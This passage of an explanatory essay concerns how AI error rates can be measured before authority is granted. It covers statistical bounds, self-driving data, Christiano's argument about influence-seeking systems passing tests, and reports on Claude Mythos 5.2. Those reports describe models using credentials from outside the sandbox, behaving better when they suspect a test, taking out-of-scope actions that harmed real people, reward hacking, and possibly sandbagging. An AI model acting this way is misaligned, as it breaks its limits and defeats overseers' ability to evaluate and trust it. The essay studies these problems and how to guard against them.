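With these figures, a system with an officer is safer than one that raises a tenth as many false alarms but acts without one. But the 99% is a guess, and nobody can measure the true rate because there have been so few serious alarms. Petrov is also famous because he was right, and other officers might have followed the computer.

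The officer's check is most useful when it draws on something other than the system that raised the alarm. Petrov had radar reports and his own idea of how a war would start. If AI combined the satellite and radar data into one verdict, an officer who saw only that verdict would have little reason to reject it, so the officer would tend to be wrong when the AI was.

Automating the relay of launch orders could, however, make a mistaken nuclear launch less likely. A country that fears losing its leaders and weapons in a first strike may feel that it has to launch as soon as a warning arrives. Leaders who are confident that they can strike back later have less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter, which could pass on launch orders if an attack destroyed the command. By most accounts, Perimeter still left the final decision to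 officers in a bunker.

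## Whether errors can be measured before authority is granted

An organisation deciding whether to let a system act alone needs to estimate how often it will make mistakes. Common errors are fairly easy to measure. A bank, for example, can run new fraud software on last year's payments and count the mistakes. But the rarest errors may not appear in any trial of practical size, and good results are less reassuring if the system recognised that it was being tested and behaved well for that reason.

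### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same chance p of a serious error on every decision, and the errors are independent. The chance of n decisions in a row without an error is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean record, statisticians usually look for the p that would make such a record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

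p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. After n trials without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A hospital whose software has made no mistakes in 300 cases can rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 0.9%.

| What the trial has to show | Clean trials needed |
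|---|---|
| Fewer than one error in 1,000 decisions | 3,000 decisions |
| Fewer than one error in a million decisions | 3 million decisions |
| No more deaths per mile than human drivers cause | 275 million miles |
| No more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours |

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, estimates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Just to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the human rate). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles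 at the human rate.

The last row is the target that aviation regulators set for failures that could destroy an airliner. A thousand aircraft flying around the clock would need more than 340 years to reach three billion hours.

Safe systems can also fail such trials. A system whose true error rate is a tenth of the limit still has a 26% chance of making at least one error during the trial. A single death would raise Kalra and Paddock's required test distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

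The rule also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Waymo's cars have driven almost 275 million miles, but using many versions of the software, and strictly speaking the count of miles restarts with each new version. Running an agent many times on one task doesn't help much, because agents often fail on the same tasks each time.

### What engineers do instead

Aircraft engineers can't test for three billion hours, so they calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose each of two flight computers fails once in 100,000 hours, a rate that takes only 300,000 hours of testing without a failure to show. If the failures are independent, both computers will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

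The weak point of this method is its assumption that the two computers fail independently. If one failure in 100 has a cause that also disables the other computer, such as a shared software fault, both will fail together about once in ten million hours, a thousand times more often than if their failures were independent. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of the same program, written separately by students. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Different large language models also make many of the same mistakes. Engineers can't break a model's judgement into parts with known failure rates, so the method works better for the hardware that runs an AI system than for its decisions.

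Simulation lets engineers study accidents that nearly happened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained employee at the wheel. Whenever the employee took over, engineers simulated what the software would have done in the next few seconds. In more than 99.9% of cases, the simulated car touched nothing. The rest added 29 simulated contacts to the 18 that really happened, so counting only the real contacts would have missed most of them.

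But the simulations rely on a model of how other drivers would have reacted. The model gave a single response to each situation, although real drivers' reaction times vary. Schwall and colleagues call the results "informative, but not definitive". The simulations also start from events on the road, so they can't show what the software would do in a situation that no car has encountered.

A company can also release a system in stages. Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles with an employee on board and 65,000 with nobody at the wheel. One of the 18 real contacts happened during the driverless miles. None of the 47 real and simulated contacts was likely to cause a life-threatening injury. But even 6.1 million miles without a death can't rule out a death rate 45 times that of human drivers.

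The rule of three gives a rough guide to how fast a company can safely expand an AI system's authority. After 1,000 decisions without an error, the error rate could still be 0.3%, so the next 10,000 could contain 30 errors. The same figure of 30 applies to any tenfold expansion after a clean record. A company might accept 30 wrong refunds to discover a fault, but not 30 plane crashes, so staged release works best when individual errors are bearable and somebody notices them quickly.

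### Systems that pass every test

All these methods assume that a system will keep behaving as it did in the trial. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explains why that assumption might be false.

Christiano starts with the difference between what people want and what they can measure. A police force may want less crime but train its software to reduce reported crime. At first, both fall. A more powerful system might also reduce reports by discouraging complaints or hiding failures. The measured error rate would then fall while the real one rose. People can improve the measure when they notice the problem, but he expects this to become harder as the systems become more complicated.

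His second argument is that a system that seeks influence may pass the same tests as one that shares its developers' goals. Developers train AI by trying many variations and keeping those that score well. A system that seeks influence has a good reason to score well, because developers give more authority to systems that do. If developers add a test of whether a system seems trustworthy, a system seeking influence will try to pass that too.

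Such a system would behave well, and could build an excellent record, for as long as people could switch it off or undo the damage. Christiano expects this to change once people rely on so many automated systems that they could not recover if the systems failed together. He thinks the change would probably come during a war, a cyberattack or some other crisis.

A safety test would reveal little about whether a system shares its developers' goals or is only pretending to. Suppose the chance that it is pretending is 10%, and that sincere systems pass the test 95% of the time and pretenders 99% of the time. A system that passes then has a 10.4% chance of being a pretender. The developers should be slightly less confident that the system is sincere than they were before the test, though they probably feel reassured.

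Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. He thinks it could happen by default, because influence is useful for many goals and training could easily miss the intended one. But developers change systems gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly what people want before it is capable of sophisticated pretence. In tests, current models' failures on long tasks also seem more random than goal-directed. That is some evidence against the theory for now, although these tests would not detect a system that hid its goals well.

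The theory is hard to refute because it predicts good behaviour until it is too late. But researchers can check whether models recognise tests and behave differently in them, as the theory assumes.

### Claude Mythos 5.2

Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic tested it in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach. Most tasks had no solution inside the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

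The last column comes from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. It gives the share of transcripts, from a separate set of tests, in which the model's internal activity suggested that awareness of a test had shaped one of its choices.

| Model | Used outside credentials or files | Awareness of a test shaped a choice |
|---|---|---|
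| Mythos 5 | 39% | – |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release and published results in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The model may not have believed it was being evaluated in all of those runs, since a careful model might raise the question whenever a task looks odd.

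The hopeful explanation is that Anthropic trained Mythos 5.2 to behave better, and the table gives some support for this. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had almost the same score for test awareness, yet Mythos 5.1 used outside credentials or files more than six times as often. Test awareness, at least as Anthropic measured it, can't explain that difference. But the comparison is indirect because the two columns come from different tests.

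The worrying interpretation is that Mythos 5.2 behaved well because it suspected a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) supports this interpretation with an experiment on Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. In one environment that tempts models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when told at the start of the instructions that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Adding the same line made almost no difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The result is tentative because it comes from a single environment and a couple of days' work.

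Both readings could be partly right, and the balance between them matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and 20% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of test runs but only 10% of real tasks, its misbehavior rate would be 2.9% in testing and 18.1% in ordinary use.

Nobody has published the figures needed to do this calculation for Mythos 5.2. Cheema mainly criticises Anthropic for measuring how often the model was aware of a test but giving little or no estimate of how that awareness changed its behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in October, Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether training or test awareness explained why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better.

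Anthropic acknowledges that the model's suspicions make its behaviour in real use harder to predict. It rates the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low, and says it also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal use and outside testing. In August it had already raised its general rating for such risks from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the low rating. But he worries that because Anthropic justifies each model by describing how it differs from the last one, it could keep relying on an argument after many small changes have together made it invalid.

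The 3.1% figure is good evidence that Mythos 5.2 is less likely than Mythos 5 to break the rules in conditions like those of the test. Because Anthropic designed the scenarios to provoke violations, the figure would not show how often the model breaks the rules in ordinary work, even if the model never recognized that it was being tested.

### When suspecting a test makes behaviour worse

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. AISI ran cybersecurity tests on Mythos 5 with internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

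Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, so suspecting a test may have made it less careful. But it also often went ahead in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The researchers conclude that evaluators should take bad behaviour in a test seriously even if the model thought nothing was real.

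OpenAI found a similar pattern with a milder kind of misbehaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. All six respected them less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The test cases matched the real ones only approximately.

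The model's results depended on what it thought the test was for. It succeeded in 61% of attempts where it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 23% of those where it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, perhaps because it took the warning for a trick. When Hsu and Arnesen told models only that they were in an evaluation, the results did not change significantly. Telling them the right or wrong purpose shifted the results a lot, in opposite directions. That fits the experiment with Fable 5.2, in which the added line revealed what the benchmark measured.

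A test can therefore overstate or understate how often a model misbehaves, and its designers may not know which. It can still help rank models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models that scored better on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use.

A model might also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous skills, according to Anthropic's 2026 risk report, as described in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A developer could then give the model authority without knowing what it can do.

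### Forecasting errors from real conversations

One remedy is to make tests look more like ordinary work. In AISI's simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, models considered the possibility of a test much less often than in an earlier setup.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) went further by using real ChatGPT conversations with an older OpenAI model. The researchers removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the frequency of each kind served as a forecast of how often it would occur after release. Once the new model was released, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations to test the forecasts. Models showed signs of suspecting a test about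 as rarely in these simulations as in real use.

When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. A conventional test made of difficult prompts was right 54% of the time on the same categories. The method's forecasts of exact rates were less accurate. In the worst case, the predicted rate of one form of reward hacking in GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, the method's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

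The rule of three limits this method too. Williams and colleagues set the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, the lowest rate that 100,000 conversations without any misbehaviour could rule out. Misbehaviour just below that rate could still happen nearly 30,000 times in a billion conversations.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they use tools, and an inconsistent reply from a simulated tool can reveal that the setting is artificial. OpenAI has AI agents search for situations in which a model misbehaves. This can uncover failures too rare to appear in a random sample, but it doesn't show how common they are, because the agents look for the worst cases.

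### When few people still do the job

Comparing machines with people requires people who still do the job. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), the law professors Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr and the computer scientist Joelle Pineau argue that medicine could run short of such people.

One argument starts with malpractice law, which expects doctors to meet the accepted standard of care. Once machines are clearly better than doctors at diagnosis, a court may decide that ignoring the machine is negligent. Hospitals and insurers would then have a strong reason to let the machine decide. They would have less reason to pay for doctors who can diagnose without it, and fewer students would learn how.

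This would remove the human baseline and many of the people who could spot the machine's errors. It could also spoil the data, because developers train diagnostic software partly on what doctors have written in medical records. If most new records contain a machine's diagnoses, later versions may learn the mistakes of earlier ones, and doctors will find it harder to check the results.

Fewer people checking can even make a system look better:

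recorded error rate = true error rate × share of errors that someone notices

If a machine in a hospital errs on 4% of cases and the staff notice three quarters of the errors, the recorded error rate is 3%. If so many experts leave that the staff notice only a quarter, the recorded rate falls to 1%. The hospital might give the machine more authority because of the lower rate, although the machine makes as many errors as before.

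How serious this is depends on whether errors become apparent without anyone looking for them. Crashes and missed cancers usually do, but a needless prescription or a wrongly refused loan may leave no trace. In bail and lending, the selective labels problem already hides much of the evidence.

A human baseline is still needed after machines have clearly outperformed doctors, because diseases, treatments and patients change, unlike the arithmetic that calculators took over from clerks. If a machine's miss rate rose from 10% to 15% over a decade, a hospital would want to know whether the cases had become harder for everyone or the machine had fallen behind, and it could not find out from old figures for doctors.

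Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau want to change liability law so that doctors keep a meaningful part in diagnosis. This would preserve their skills, but it could also harm patients. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, when the AI was better than the people working with it, the two together did worse than the AI alone.

### Measuring after the handover

Regulators can track errors without having a person approve every decision. The simplest way is to require companies to report incidents along with the number of decisions their systems made or miles their cars drove. Regulators would also need these figures for each type of case and level of authority, since a change in the mix can hide a change in how often the system makes errors on a given type of case. But the reports would include only the errors that somebody noticed.

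Random audits can find errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. Suppose a system makes a million decisions a year and errs on 1% of them. If experts examine 2,000 decisions chosen at random, they should find about 20 errors and can estimate the error rate at between about 0.6% and 1.4%. The experts should judge each case before seeing the system's answer, so that it doesn't influence them. Auditing real decisions also avoids much of the trouble with tests, because there is no artificial setting for the system to detect. However, an audit of 2,000 cases would almost certainly miss an error that occurs once in a million decisions.

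An organisation can also keep some cases for people. Suppose it handles a million cases a year and gives people a random 1% of them. If people err on 3% of cases and the machine errs on 1%, this will add about 200 errors a year, but the organisation will learn the human error rate to within about a third of a percentage point, and its staff will stay in practice. If 200 errors are too many, people can decide the same 10,000 cases separately while the machine's answers take effect. This takes only their time, though they may be less careful when their decisions have no effect.

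These remedies measure common errors, so guarding against rare disasters requires limits on authority itself. An organisation that can't show that a failure is rarer than one in a million can still limit the damage from each one, for example by capping how much money an agent may send without approval. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues that developers should rely less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. If permission expires, the operator must show a good record with the current version and in current conditions to renew it. This protects people only while they can still refuse to renew it, an ability Christiano fears they will lose.
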